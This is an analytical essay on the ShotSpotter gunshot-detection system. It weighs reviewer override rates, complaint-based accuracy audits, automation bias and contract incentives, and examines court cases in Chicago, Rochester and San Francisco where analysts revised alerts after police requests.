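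A person can recognise some of these sounds from the sounds around the bang. For example, a helicopter thuds at a steady beat, and a rocket may whistle before it bursts. Reviewers can also play recordings from several sensors and see which sensors picked up the sound. ICJIA's *Police Technology*, a guide from Illinois's criminal justice research agency, says that fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can trigger false reports, but that human review can reduce them.

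Tom Chittum, the company's vice president of analytics and forensic services, told the Associated Press that data from millions of reviewed incidents "proves that human review adds value, accuracy and consistency". To prove this, the company would need to know what the sounds were and show that the labels were right more often after review than before. The figures it has made public measure only how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm and how often customers complain.

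### Two override rates

In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time, and that it employed them "for the 10% of the time where they disagree with the machine." It did not answer when reporters later asked whether the ratio still held.

The Chicago figures look very different. In February 2022 Gary Bunyard, a company vice president, wrote to a joint committee of the city council with eleven months of data from 2021. According to Max, who cites the letter, reviewers rejected 648,332 of the algorithm's 691,392 gunfire classifications and confirmed 43,060. That is a rejection rate of 94%. (Max has an interest here, since he represented Michael Williams, the defendant in the Chicago murder case in which a reviewer changed a firecracker to a gunshot.)

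The two figures may count different things. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 sounds. The software discards 894 of them as obviously not gunfire and sends the other 106 to reviewers, who reject 100 and confirm six. The reviewers rejected 94% of the sounds they heard. But if we count the 894 discarded sounds as agreement, people and software disagreed about only 100 sounds in 1,000, or 10%.

This would reconcile the figures, but it doesn't fit the company's words well, because reviewers can't agree with the machine about a sound they never heard. It would also require about 6.5 million sounds just for the Chicago rejections to make up 10%. That isn't impossible, since the company's website mentioned classifying 14 million sounds, according to Associated Press' *How AI-Powered Tech Landed Man in Jail with Scant Evidence* (2021), though the period is unclear.

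Another possibility is that the 691,392 "gunfire classifications" included sounds the software rated as unlikely to be gunfire. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* describes software that gives each incident a percentage probability of gunfire. If the sounds sent to reviewers had an average probability of 6%, a 94% rejection rate would match the software's estimates. SoundThinking's descriptions partly support this reading. The company told the Associated Press in 2021 that the only thing the classifier does independently is dismiss sounds that aren't gunshots. But its sample court report says reviewers receive sounds the server has classified as possible gunfire, which is closer to Max's wording.

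The 90% might also refer only to published alerts, or to a different set of cities. One outside source, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024), is closer to the Chicago figure. It states that most of the activity ShotSpotter's sensors detect is reviewed and dismissed as non-gunfire, but it gives no percentage. The conflict can't be resolved without the company's definition of agreement.

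### What an override rate leaves out

Even if the override rate were undisputed, we could not tell from it whether reviewers make the labels more accurate. Suppose an algorithm labels each of 100 sounds as either gunfire or not gunfire and gets 90 right, and reviewers then reverse ten of its labels. Accuracy rises to 100% if those ten labels were the algorithm's ten mistakes, but falls to 80% if all ten were correct.

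In between, each reversal that fixes a mistake adds one correct label, and each one that spoils a correct label removes one. If k of the ten reversals fix mistakes, the number of correct labels is

90 + k − (10 − k) = 80 + 2k.

Reviewers improve the algorithm's accuracy only if more than half of their reversals are right. If the algorithm labeled 90 of 100 sounds correctly and reviewers reversed ten of the 100 labels at random, they would on average fix one mistake and spoil nine correct labels, leaving 82 right.

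Max argues that the Chicago data allow only two explanations, that the algorithm is highly inaccurate or that reviewers are overturning its correct answers. A third explanation is that SoundThinking set the software to pass on anything that might be gunfire and leave the decision to people, in which case reviewers would be expected to reject most of what it flags. In the company's *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter® Technology*, its chief executive, Ralph Clark, describes the algorithm in roughly this way, saying it removes obvious non-gunshots such as aerial fireworks and helicopters so that reviewers can concentrate on fewer sounds.

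The Chicago figures are some evidence in favour of review. The software sent reviewers roughly 2,070 sounds a day, and they issued about 130 alerts. Chicago surely did not have 2,000 incidents of gunfire a day, so most of the rejections must have been right. Sending the software's output straight to the police would have been useless.

Reviewers can be right about nearly everything they reject and still send many false alerts. If they had wrongly confirmed just 2% of the sounds that weren't gunfire, they would have sent about 13,000 false alerts, or 30% of all alerts. Overall accuracy can be high even when every alert is false. If 43,060 of the 691,392 sounds had been gunfire, and reviewers had missed all of them and confirmed 43,060 other sounds instead, 87.5% of their labels would still have been correct.

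The same problem affects the company's internal standard. Clark says it holds each reviewer to 99.9% "aggregate classification accuracy" every month. If that covers every sound reviewed, an error rate of 0.1% in Chicago would mean 691 mistakes in the eleven months. Even if all of those were false alerts, they would be only 1.6% of alerts. But Clark doesn't explain who decides which labels were wrong, or from what evidence.

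The Chicago data also count only sounds that the software passed as gunfire and people rejected. They leave out sounds that the software labeled as something else and people changed to gunfire, as with the Chicago firecracker. Reviewers could be excellent at the first kind of correction and still make poor decisions about the second. They also can't recover a real gunshot that the software has discarded, because they never hear it.

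### An accuracy rate made of complaints

The company's main evidence is a 97% accuracy rate. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned, puts accuracy at 97.63% in 2022 and 97.69% for the three years before. Customers said that no gunfire had occurred in 0.36% of cases. These rates cover a large number of alerts, including 291,726 in 2021 alone.

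Edgeworth checked that the company's records of possible errors were complete and consistent, and recalculated the rates from them. It did not listen to the recordings to check the reviewers' labels. The company opens a ticket when a customer, usually a police department, reports a possible error, then investigates and decides whether there was one. It may find a false alert, a shooting that the sensors detected but nobody reported to police, a shooting the sensors missed, or a location that was off by more than 25 metres. It may also decide that the customer was mistaken, or that the system was never meant to detect the shot, for example because someone fired indoors or used a weapon smaller than .25 calibre (the audit says "less than 25mm", but presumably means .25 calibre).

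An alert that nobody complains about therefore counts as correct. If 300 of every 1,000 alerts were false and police reported 1% of those, the company would learn of three and calculate a false positive rate of 0.3%. This is close to the published rate, but the audit does not show that the true rate is near 30%.

Police seem to report few false alerts. *Research Findings*, on the campaign site End Police Surveillance, claims that Chicago police never complain when an alert leads to nothing. That may be slightly too strong. Williams's defence subpoenaed all the reclassification notices that Chicago's police and emergency centre had sent the company in 2020, and it received 27. But over 2020 and part of 2021, Chicago police found no evidence of gunfire after 37,274 of 41,830 alerts, so they were not reporting every fruitless search as an error, and they would have been wrong to do so.

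Edgeworth Analytics tested whether differences in customer reporting affected its accuracy figures. Its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the previous edition, excluded the tenth of customers who reported least, and the lowest accuracy rate for any year was then 96.65%. In another test, the auditors assumed that customers who reported very little had reported as often as those who reported slightly more, and that all the extra reports were real errors. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

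These tests show that the average isn't being raised by a few police departments that don't report false alerts, but they can't detect underreporting that all departments share. If every department reported only one in a hundred of its false alerts, the tests would find no differences between them.

The audit probably undercounts missed shots as well, because police can't tell the company about a missed shooting that nobody reported to them. The company's own case for its product is that most gunfire goes unreported, and Edgeworth opens by citing a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents are never reported to police. Missed shootings that wound someone are much more likely to come to light, which may be why false alerts made up roughly one in six of the audit's errors between 2019 and 2021.

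Contextual bias can also affect how the company identifies reviewers' mistakes. When police say that a dismissed sound was a shooting, the company's staff re-examine it already knowing what the police think, and their decision determines whether the original reviewer is counted as wrong. A reviewer who labels sounds as the police would will generate no complaints, whether or not the police are right.

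*The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) makes the general objection that customer reports are no substitute for measuring false positives and false negatives under realistic conditions. On its website, SoundThinking answers the question of whether it or any customer has ever tested the system for false alerts. It begins by citing a high accuracy rate and a false positive rate of 0.5%, both based on customer reports. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charge that the company has never published validation results. The company has published the Pittsburgh test, but that test used only real gunfire, so it couldn't show whether anyone would mistake a firework for a gunshot. Evaluators of another detection system, SECURES, set off firecrackers in Virginia for this purpose.

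### Thirteen per cent confirmed

Critics cite an audit of New York police responses to ShotSpotter alerts. The comptroller's auditors found that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings.

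The 87% of alerts that police didn't confirm may include real shootings. Police count a shooting as confirmed if they find evidence such as a casing, a victim, a video or a witness, or if someone calls 911 to report it. In its letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking objected that a shooting can easily leave none of these. People who fire from cars may drive off with the casings, witnesses may refuse to talk, and cameras don't cover every street. The company also sent recordings of several unconfirmed alerts and said even an untrained listener could tell they were gunfire. If the company is right, some unconfirmed alerts were real, but because it chose the recordings, they can't be used to estimate how many.

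If officers were right about the 122 alerts they classed as gunfire and the 47 they classed as something else, between 13% and 95% of all the alerts were real gunfire. This range may be too narrow, because a 911 caller can mistake a firework for a gunshot just as a reviewer can, and a casing may come from an earlier shooting.

The 5% gets less attention than the 13% but is more interesting. It includes alerts that police attributed to sounds such as firecrackers, and it is about fourteen times the false positive rate in the Edgeworth audit. New York may have had a worse month than other places. Or police may have recorded false alerts in their own system without reporting them to the company, or reported them and the company disagreed.

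Neither figure separates the reviewers' work from the software's. An unfounded alert could come from a sound that both the software and the reviewer got wrong, or from one that the software got right. The 13% also covers only alerts, so it leaves out real shootings that a reviewer dismissed.

The comptroller's report gives a rough count of wrongly dismissed shootings. The contract tracks "false negatives", meaning shootings that the sensors detected but a reviewer or the software dismissed, and that police later reported to the company. Manhattan had 57 in 2022, against 1,518 published alerts. Because police knew that the 57 were shootings, it is fairer to compare them with the alerts that police confirmed. If police confirmed between 8% and 20% of Manhattan's alerts, as they did citywide in the months sampled, there were between about 120 and 300 confirmed alerts. Between about 16% and 32%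 of the known shootings that the sensors detected would then have been dismissed.

This estimate is crude because the company's worst results in New York were in Manhattan, apparently due to noise and tall buildings, and because the count doesn't separate reviewers' mistakes from the software's. It still suggests that dismissing real gunfire is not a negligible problem.

Public data on false alerts from other cities are scarce. Wired reported that San José appeared to be the only city requiring its police to disclose the accuracy of their gunshot detection system. Newer research has mostly addressed other questions. A fact sheet from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) cites a causal analysis of ShotSpotter in Detroit by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues. Two of the researchers, Divya Ramjee and Tian An Wong, described it to The Conversation as a study of how effective the technology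 was in its first two years there. A system could fail to reduce shootings even if reviewers labelled every sound correctly, so a study of effectiveness can't establish how often reviewers are wrong.

### The algorithm's answer as context

Reviewers may miss the software's mistakes if its answer influences them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Forensic researchers have studied this bias in fingerprint examiners, who compare a print from a crime scene with a list of candidates that a database search has ranked by similarity.

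In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2011), Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of possible matches ranked by an algorithm, as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the true match. Its position affected how often the examiners missed it. They also made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Max, who cites the experiment, adds that the algorithm's output led examiners to look less thoroughly at some candidates.

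This study is better evidence than most research on case information because professional examiners made tens of thousands of comparisons during their ordinary work, and the researchers knew where each true match was. It also shows that a machine can influence experts without giving a conclusion, since the examiners received only an ordered list of candidates from it.

Stewart and Kukucka's 2025 face-recognition experiment tested a more explicit cue. In the part without stories about the suspects, the researchers randomly assigned each of three faces a high, medium or low confidence score. Participants tended to rate the face with the high score as looking most like the robber, and most often misidentified it as the robber. The score seems to have affected how similar the faces looked to participants as well as which one they chose, though trained reviewers might do better than these members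 of the public.

Following a machine is sometimes the right choice. Seeing the voice system's answer helped the listeners in Basu and colleagues' study, who were less accurate than the system. Whether a gunshot reviewer should defer to ShotSpotter's algorithm likewise depends on which of the two is more accurate, and the company has published no test comparing them.

Treating the algorithm as a second opinion can make a reviewer overconfident, because both analyse the same recording. Suppose a sound has a sharp onset, which is three times as likely with gunfire as with anything else. A reviewer who starts from even odds should put the probability of gunfire at 75%. If the algorithm also says gunfire because of the sharp onset, the probability should stay at 75%. But a reviewer who treats its answer as independent evidence, also worth a factor of three, would multiply the two factors and arrive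 at odds of nine to one, or 90%.

Until June 2022, ShotSpotter's reviewers could see the algorithm's confidence scores. In its 2021 reply to the Associated Press, SoundThinking said that reviewers checked the algorithm's probability that a sound was gunfire, but that this did not determine whether they published an alert. That may well be true, but the participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were also free to ignore the scores. Still, reviewers didn't always defer to the algorithm. In the Chicago case, a reviewer overruled its firecracker label, which had a confidence score of 98%.

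The company told the Associated Press that it removed the score "to prioritize other elements that are more highly correlated to accurate human-trained assessment." This sounds as though the company compared the score with other cues and found it less useful, which would be a good reason to hide it. That isn't quite the same as saying the score biased reviewers, and the company did not name the other elements or give any results.

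Whatever the reason for the change, it should make reviewers more independent. If the score had been misleading them, labels should have become more accurate in the second half of 2022. The audited accuracy rate barely changed, from 97.82% in 2021 to 97.63% in 2022. But that rate is based on complaints, so it could hardly have shown an improvement in doubtful cases, which customers are least able to check.

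Reviewers can still infer something from the fact that the software has not discarded a sound, but this can't have been a very strong cue in Chicago, where they confirmed only 6% of those sounds. If the software had classified the 691,392 sounds as gunfire, reviewers were routinely overruling it, and automation bias towards gunfire can't have been overwhelming. It could still have led reviewers to confirm some doubtful sounds.

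People also influence the algorithm. Clark has said that "real-world feedback loops from humans" improve the machine's classifications, and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes that the company uses police reports as "ground truth" to train it. This feedback can correct the algorithm if the people are right. But if reviewers regularly mistake a certain kind of nail gun for a pistol, and the company trains the algorithm on their labels, the algorithm will learn to make the same mistake. Reviewers and the algorithm will then agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

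### Less than a minute, and two kinds of mistake

Reviewers have little time to resist any of these influences. The software sent them a sound from Chicago every 42 seconds on average, and the same two review centres also served more than a hundred other cities. The rate must have been far higher on the Fourth of July. Geoffrey Morrison, the voice researcher who worked with Basu, told the Associated Press that people under great pressure are more likely to make mistakes. A reviewer in a hurry has less time to replay a clip or compare several sensors, and so is less likely to find a reason to disagree with the software.

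Pressure should make both missed shootings and false alerts more common. Someone may bleed to death after a missed shooting, while a false alert usually wastes police time. In June 2023, New York officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one. False alerts can also harm people nearby. Max describes a man in Dayton, Ohio, whom police stopped and searched because he was walking near the site of an alert. They found no sign of a shooting, but they found drugs, and he went to prison.

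A reviewer who knew the cost of each error could work out how sure to be before sending an alert. If p is the probability that the sound was gunfire, dismissing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Publishing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alert. Publishing is better when

p > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, the reviewer should publish anything with more than a 10% chance of being gunfire. The operations document's "100% certainty" would make sense only if false alerts were infinitely worse than misses, which neither the police nor the company is likely to believe.

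The company's own incentives also seem to push reviewers towards publishing, because a missed shooting probably angers city officials more than a single firework published as gunfire. In December 2022 the system missed a shooting in Chicago in which 55 rounds were fired and two men were wounded. According to internal emails seen by South Side Weekly, a city official demanded an explanation, and Bunyard told senior colleagues, "I got my head handed to me".

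New York's contract builds in the same imbalance. To meet its target, the company has to score at least 90% on this formula:

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives).

If the vendor falls short of its target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. Every published alert counts in the vendor's favour, so false alerts raise its score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 published alerts, 25 missed shootings and five false negatives, for a score of 78%. If reviewers had published another 165 alerts that month, all of them false, the score would have been 90%.

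There is no evidence that reviewers did anything like this, and the company was still missing its Manhattan target in December. The company also calls the claim that it isn't contractually liable for false alerts "absolutely false", so other contracts or clauses may penalise them. Still, the New York City Comptroller correctly pointed out that the target doesn't take false alerts into account.

A low threshold can be reasonable for sending a patrol car, but it becomes a problem when people later forget how low it was. If reviewers publish every sound with at least a 10% chance of being gunfire, some alerts will have a 90% chance of being something else, but the officer's screen will show gunfire for all of them. A detective who reads an alert the next day can't tell how likely it was to be gunfire, and may reasonably take it as confirmation that someone fired a gun.

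## What analysts knew when they changed a label, a place or a shot count

Chicago detectives relied on a ShotSpotter alert in 2020 when they accused a man named Michael Williams of murder. Critics say the company's staff changed their findings to suit the police in his case and others, which the company denies. A police theory can influence only someone who has heard it, so it matters when each change happened and what the police had told the person who made it.

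### A firecracker in Chicago

On the night of May 31, 2020, Williams, 64, gave a ride to Safarain Herring, 25. Someone shot Herring in the head, and Williams took him to a hospital. Herring died two days later. Williams says it was a drive-by shooting, but prosecutors believed he had shot Herring inside his car.

According to VICE's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021), 19 sensors picked up a sharp noise at 11:46 p.m. The algorithm labelled it a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. This took less than a minute, according to a company statement quoted in SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022).

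Police can't have had a theory about Williams by then. They located the shooting from the reviewer's alert, and then relied on video that showed his car stopped on the same block at 11:46. The one-minute figure comes from the company, but it would have to be badly wrong for the reviewer to have heard such a theory.

The context the reviewer might have known suggested a firecracker. People were protesting in Chicago that weekend over the murder of George Floyd, and some were lighting fireworks. Automation bias would also have favoured keeping the algorithm's label. The reviewer may have tended to label sounds as gunfire, or may simply have thought this one sounded like a gun.

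In a later complaint against VICE, ShotSpotter called the reviewer "unquestionably correct" because a gunshot killed Herring. His death shows that someone fired a gun, but not that this noise was the shot. The video is better evidence. If the car carrying Herring was at that junction when the sensors detected the noise there, it was probably the shot that hit him.

Both the prosecutors' account and Williams's include a gunshot, so the new label did not favour the prosecutors'. If anything, it fitted their account less well, because ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago covers guns fired "fully outdoors in free space" and excludes those fired in vehicles.

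### An address a mile away

The more serious accusation was that the company had changed the shot's recorded location. Williams's public defender wrote in a court motion that the system had first located the sound at 5700 South Lake Shore Drive, a mile from where prosecutors said the murder took place. The original version of the VICE report said that an analyst had changed the coordinates months later to a spot near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. This would have been a strong sign of contextual bias, since the change would have come after police had a suspect and would have moved the location closer to his car.

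The real-time alert gave both coordinates and a street address. The coordinates pointed to the junction of South Stony Island Avenue and East 63rd Street, on the edge of a large park. The address was that of the park, whose entrance is about a mile from the junction. The later forensic report kept the junction and replaced the address with a closer one. ShotSpotter included a screenshot of the alert in its complaint, and VICE eventually added an editor's note saying that court documents showed the same intersection in both the alert and the report.

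There was therefore no relocation. Even an analyst who knew everything about the case could have corrected the address without bias, because anyone can check an address against coordinates on a map. The correction was also needed, since an officer who followed the printed address could have ended up a mile from the shooting. However, the company slightly overstated its defence when its 2022 motion quoted a statement that neither the coordinates nor the address changed at any time, which is true of the alert but not of the address in the forensic report.

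The company sued VICE in Delaware in October 2021 for more than $300 million over the article, a podcast and several tweets by Jason Koebler, the editor of VICE's technology site. In one tweet, Koebler wrote that a ShotSpotter employee had testified that police ask the company to "invent gunshots where they did not exist". The employee, Paul Greene, had actually said that police ask the company to search for additional audio. VICE has corrected the claim about the coordinates.

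We know less about what the forensic analyst was thinking. Detectives may well have had a suspect by the time the analyst went back to the recording and agreed with both the label and the coordinates. Contextual bias can lead an analyst to keep a label as well as to change it. Someone who knew nothing about the case might have agreed too, or might have had doubts about a sound that the algorithm had classified as a firecracker with high confidence.

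ShotSpotter says it did contradict the prosecutors once it learned their theory, by reminding them that its evidence would not support a shot inside a car. They then dropped the case, according to the complaint. Two months earlier, the company's lawyers had suggested only that prosecutors probably didn't defend the evidence because they were already abandoning the case. If the company's later account is right, knowing the theory did not stop it from giving an unwelcome answer, although pointing out an exclusion in a contract is easier than changing one's mind about a doubtful sound.

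The most important influence in this case seems to have been the company's on the police. Williams spent 11 months in jail. The MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Complaint* (2022), filed in his lawsuit against the city, alleges that officers improperly relied on the alert to accuse him.

### From a helicopter to five gunshots

In Rochester, by contrast, police asked for another review of the audio before anyone at the company had labelled it gunfire. On the evening of April 1, 2016, Officer Joseph Ferrigno approached a car that he thought belonged to a wanted man. Silvon Simmons, a passenger, ran, and Ferrigno fired four shots at him, hitting him with three. Ferrigno says that Simmons fired first, while Simmons says he had no gun. Nobody disputes that Ferrigno fired four times, so a fifth shot on the audio would suggest that someone else had fired.

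Much of what we know about the recordings comes from a 2023 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York in *Simmons v. Ferrigno, II et al*, Simmons's lawsuit against the city and the company. The software detected three noises and labelled them as a helicopter. It sent no alert because a setting called "squelch mode" was on.

Shortly after the shooting, Mark Wiater of the Rochester police asked the company if someone could "listen to a longer portion for additional shots". Shortly before 1 a.m., almost four hours after the shooting, Robert Bresler, a company employee, changed the label to "Multiple Gunshots" and the count from three to four. The record of the change includes the words "per customer". Bresler also searched a longer stretch of audio and identified another noise, about two seconds before the four, as a gunshot. On April 8, Greene completed a forensic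 report that counted five shots.

When Bresler raised the count to four, he knew that the police were interested in the noises. Another Rochester police employee, Robert Wetzel, had emailed the company that day about possible requests concerning an "officer-involved shooting", but it isn't clear whether Bresler saw the email. "Per customer" could mean that he relabelled the sound because police said it was gunfire, or that he checked it because they asked and then made up his own mind.

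Either way, he was right to change it. Ferrigno had fired four shots, so both the "helicopter" label and the count of three were wrong. This is one of the few cases in which we know part of the ground truth, and it shows how useful a request from the police can be. Without one, the company might never have rechecked a sound that its software had not classified as gunfire.

Nobody seems to have told Bresler to find five shots. A company employee asked Wiater "How many shots at this location?", but Wiater did not answer. Wiater had asked about several locations, so the question may not have been about this shooting. The judge reasonably treated his silence as evidence against a plot to invent a shot. But the question also suggests that staff were free to ask for a number that could bias their count. If the question was about this shooting, the analysts avoided hearing the number only because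 Wiater did not reply.

Wiater's request for "additional shots" was still a hint, and its strength depends on when he made it. If the count was three at the time, he might just have wanted the company to find all of Ferrigno's shots. If Bresler had already raised the count to four, the request would have implied that someone else might have fired. The ruling can be read either way on the timing.

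It is also unclear who first counted five. Greene testified at Simmons's criminal trial that the number changed to five only after his own analysis. However, Bresler had emailed an audio file with all five noises to the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, on April 1. If Greene knew about that file, his count was a check on a colleague's answer rather than a fresh one. (The email is dated the day before Bresler raised the official count to four. He may have been correcting only the original clip, which did not include the early noise, or the date may be in Californian time.)

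### Was there a fifth shot?

The early noise can't be an echo of Ferrigno's shots, because an echo arrives after the sound that caused it. An unrelated bang at that moment would also be unlikely. If the area had six sharp noises an hour, the chance of at least one in the five seconds before Ferrigno fired would be about 0.8%.

But this applies only to noises that clearly stand out. A listener who is looking for another shot may accept a fainter noise, and fainter noises are more common. If there were ten a minute, the chance of at least one in the same five seconds would be 57%. The software did not include the early noise in its original detection, which may mean the noise was weak, though the software made other mistakes that night.

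The other evidence is also mixed. Police found a gun a few feet from where Simmons fell, with a spent casing in it, but the DNA on the gun was not his. Two witnesses who were not police officers heard only four shots. Police did not test Simmons for gunshot residue, although he says he asked them to. (The Innocence Project describes the evidence as suggesting that Simmons fired two of the five shots, but after subtracting Ferrigno's four there is only one left.)

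The company denies altering any audio, and says in its complaint against VICE that each file has a code that would change if someone edited it. Greene also testified that the files' metadata showed no changes before he analysed them. Both points are good evidence against the accusation that someone manufactured a shot, but they don't show that the analysts were right to call the early noise gunfire.

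It is difficult to check how the analysts chose that noise. According to VICE's editor's note, the original recording had been deleted, and the jury heard only a redacted copy with the five alleged gunshots. Clark had approved this extract after checking that it contained only gunshots. This protected people's privacy, but it also meant staff decided what was a gunshot before anyone outside the company could listen. Without the surrounding audio, nobody can tell how many similar noises the analysts heard and ignored.

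In 2023 federal judge Frank Geraci dismissed the claims against the company. He found that the messages between police and the company showed only that it had cooperated with an investigation. Simmons had alleged a conspiracy to fabricate evidence, so the judge did not need to decide whether a request to look for more shots could make an honest analyst more inclined to hear one.

### Why the judge set aside the conviction

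In October 2017 a jury acquitted Simmons of trying to kill Ferrigno but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. The trial judge, Christopher Ciaccio, set that conviction aside a few months later. He thought the jury had rejected nearly all of Ferrigno's version of events, which left only the ShotSpotter evidence to support the conviction. "This case did not have buttressing evidence," he said, according to the Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018).

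Ciaccio also concluded that he should have excluded the recording and Greene's testimony that the noises were gunshots. Several of his reasons appear in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's 2025 ruling in *Simmons v. Ferrigno*. Greene had testified as an expert without a pretrial hearing, and Simmons had not received records he needed to cross-examine Greene effectively. Using a DVD of the audio also broke a rule of evidence that generally requires the original recording. Prosecutors said that without the ShotSpotter evidence they couldn't prove Simmons had a loaded gun, and Ciaccio dismissed the case.

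The judge did not find that Greene was biased or dishonest. But ShotSpotter, in explaining that the conviction was overturned because the split verdict left only ShotSpotter's evidence to support it, omits that the judge also decided the jury should never have heard that evidence.

Simmons's lawsuit against the police went to trial in April 2024, and he lost. This time the jury heard the recordings, but the judge did not allow any expert to say whether the noises were gunshots. The appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2025. *Court to ShotSpotter Critics* (Clark and Dooher, 2025) presents the ruling as a vindication of ShotSpotter. The ruling did reject the claim that the recordings were inadmissible, but the appeals judges did not decide how many shots there were. They wrote that a reasonable juror could take the recordings to mean "five gunshots", and they set Ciaccio's decision aside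 partly because Greene had not given an expert opinion in the civil trial.

The two verdicts don't settle the question either. The criminal jury needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that Simmons had fired, while in the lawsuit Simmons had to prove his own claims to a lower standard, so both juries could have been equally unsure about the early noise.

### A block in San Francisco

Prosecutors accused Michael Reed of shooting at a car full of people in August 2016. According to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017), the company re-analysed the recordings at the request of police and moved the shooting by about a block. When Reed's lawyer asked whether the computer had been wrong, Greene said yes.

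An innocent explanation is plausible. Greene testified that nobody had retested the neighbourhood's 46 sensors since the company installed them, although new buildings had gone up and trees had grown taller, both of which can change how sound reaches a sensor. Reed admitted firing at a passing car, in what he said was self-defence, and ShotSpotter points out that video supported the alert.

The new location is therefore probably better than the old one, but the analyst may not have found it independently. Police had nine shell casings from the scene, so they already had a good idea of where the shooting was. If they told the company where they had found the casings, and not only that the location looked wrong, that could have guided the analyst's choice of sensors. The Examiner's report does not include what the police said.

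The shot count is some evidence that analysts don't simply copy what police find. ShotSpotter recorded 11 shots, but police found only nine casings. An analyst trying to match the casings would have had a reason to stop at nine, though this assumes the analyst knew about them. Reed's lawyer used the difference to argue that someone else had fired at Reed first, while the prosecutor attributed the extra shots to a co-defendant.

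The judge admitted Greene's testimony, and ShotSpotter says its evidence has survived at least fifteen court hearings on its reliability. In several of the rulings attached to the company's complaint, judges mainly considered whether the method of locating sounds was well established. A Minnesota judge described the involvement of human reviewers as an additional check on the system. That description is fair for a reviewer who has only the recording, but less so for an analyst who already knows what the police expect.

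### How often police ask

VICE reported that analysts "frequently modify alerts" when police ask them to. ShotSpotter's lawyers correctly replied that the four cases VICE had discussed, out of hundreds in which courts have used the company's evidence, could not show how often this happens.

Greene gave better evidence when he testified at the trial of Ernesto Godinez, whom prosecutors accused of shooting a federal agent in Chicago in 2018. The first alert had indicated two gunshots, both fired by an officer. About an hour later, Chicago police asked the company to search for more audio, and Greene found five more shots. Prosecutors used a report that placed the five shots near a doorway where video showed Godinez standing. Greene told the court that such requests happen "on a semi-regular basis with all of our customers."

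Sam Klepper, a senior vice president at the company, told VICE that customers ask it to check a location "in a tiny number of cases". This is compatible with Greene's statement, partly because Greene was talking about searches for more shots, and partly because the company could receive many requests that were still few compared with its alerts. If each of 100 cities made one request a month, the company would receive 1,200 a year, while Chicago alone had about 21,000 alerts a year between 2017 and mid-2021.

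Chicago agencies sent 27 reclassification notices in 2020, or only about one for every 780 alerts in an average year. Chicago police sent 575 emails about missed gunfire in 2023, so the 27 notices may cover only some kinds of request, though requests may also have increased sharply in those three years. The notices show how often the agencies asked for a change, but not how often the company agreed.

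Changes could be common among the cases that reach court even if they are rare among alerts, because police are more likely to ask for another look when someone has been hurt or an officer has fired. For example, if Chicago prosecuted 100 people in a year using ShotSpotter evidence, and 20 of the 27 notices concerned those cases, police would have questioned one in five of the alerts used in court, compared with one in 780 overall.

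Many forensic reviews probably change very little. In a Minneapolis case that the company cites, Greene re-examined two single gunshots, moved the estimated location of one by less than a yard and made no other corrections. The company says it keeps the conclusion from every stage of review, so it should be able to count how many police requests led to little or no change, but it does not appear to have published a figure.

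ShotSpotter also says, correctly, that its evidence helps defendants. In Georgia, a judge granted a new trial to Rodney Smith, who was serving 95 years for crimes including a shooting. The system had detected gunfire near the victim's home only 19 seconds before a camera recorded Smith arriving at a shop at another address. The time of the gunfire came from the original detections, which Smith's lawyer had failed to use at trial, so the case doesn't show that analysts are as willing to revise a finding in a defendant's favour as in the prosecution's.

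### Which changes look like bias

The table sets out the changes in the order in which the shootings took place.

| Change | When | Who asked | What police had told the listener | What the company recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons: helicopter to gunfire, and three shots to four | Almost four hours after the shooting | Rochester police | Possibly to look for more shots | "Multiple Gunshots", "per customer" |
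| Simmons: four shots to five | Within a week | Rochester police | To look for more shots, but apparently not how many | Five shots in the forensic report |
| Reed: location moved about a block | Some time after the shooting | San Francisco police | Unclear | A new location |
| Godinez: two shots to seven | After police called, about an hour after the shooting | Chicago police | To look for more audio | Seven shots |
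| Williams: firecracker to gunshot | Within a minute | Nobody | Nothing | A reclassified alert |
| Williams: new street address, same coordinates | In the later forensic report | Unclear | Unclear | An address closer to the coordinates |

The police theory can't have caused the label change in Williams's case, and correcting the address there required no judgment about the sound. The change from a helicopter to four gunshots in Rochester was also a correction, even if Bresler made it because police told him what they thought. The new location in Reed's case was probably right too, but we can't tell whether the analyst would have found it without help.

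The fifth shot in Rochester and the five extra shots in the Godinez case are the changes that best fit contextual bias. In both cases, police asked analysts to look for more shots, the analysts found them, and the new count supported the prosecution. But unbiased analysts could produce the same pattern, because a search for missed shots can only raise the count or leave it unchanged, and prosecutors are more likely to use the searches that help them.

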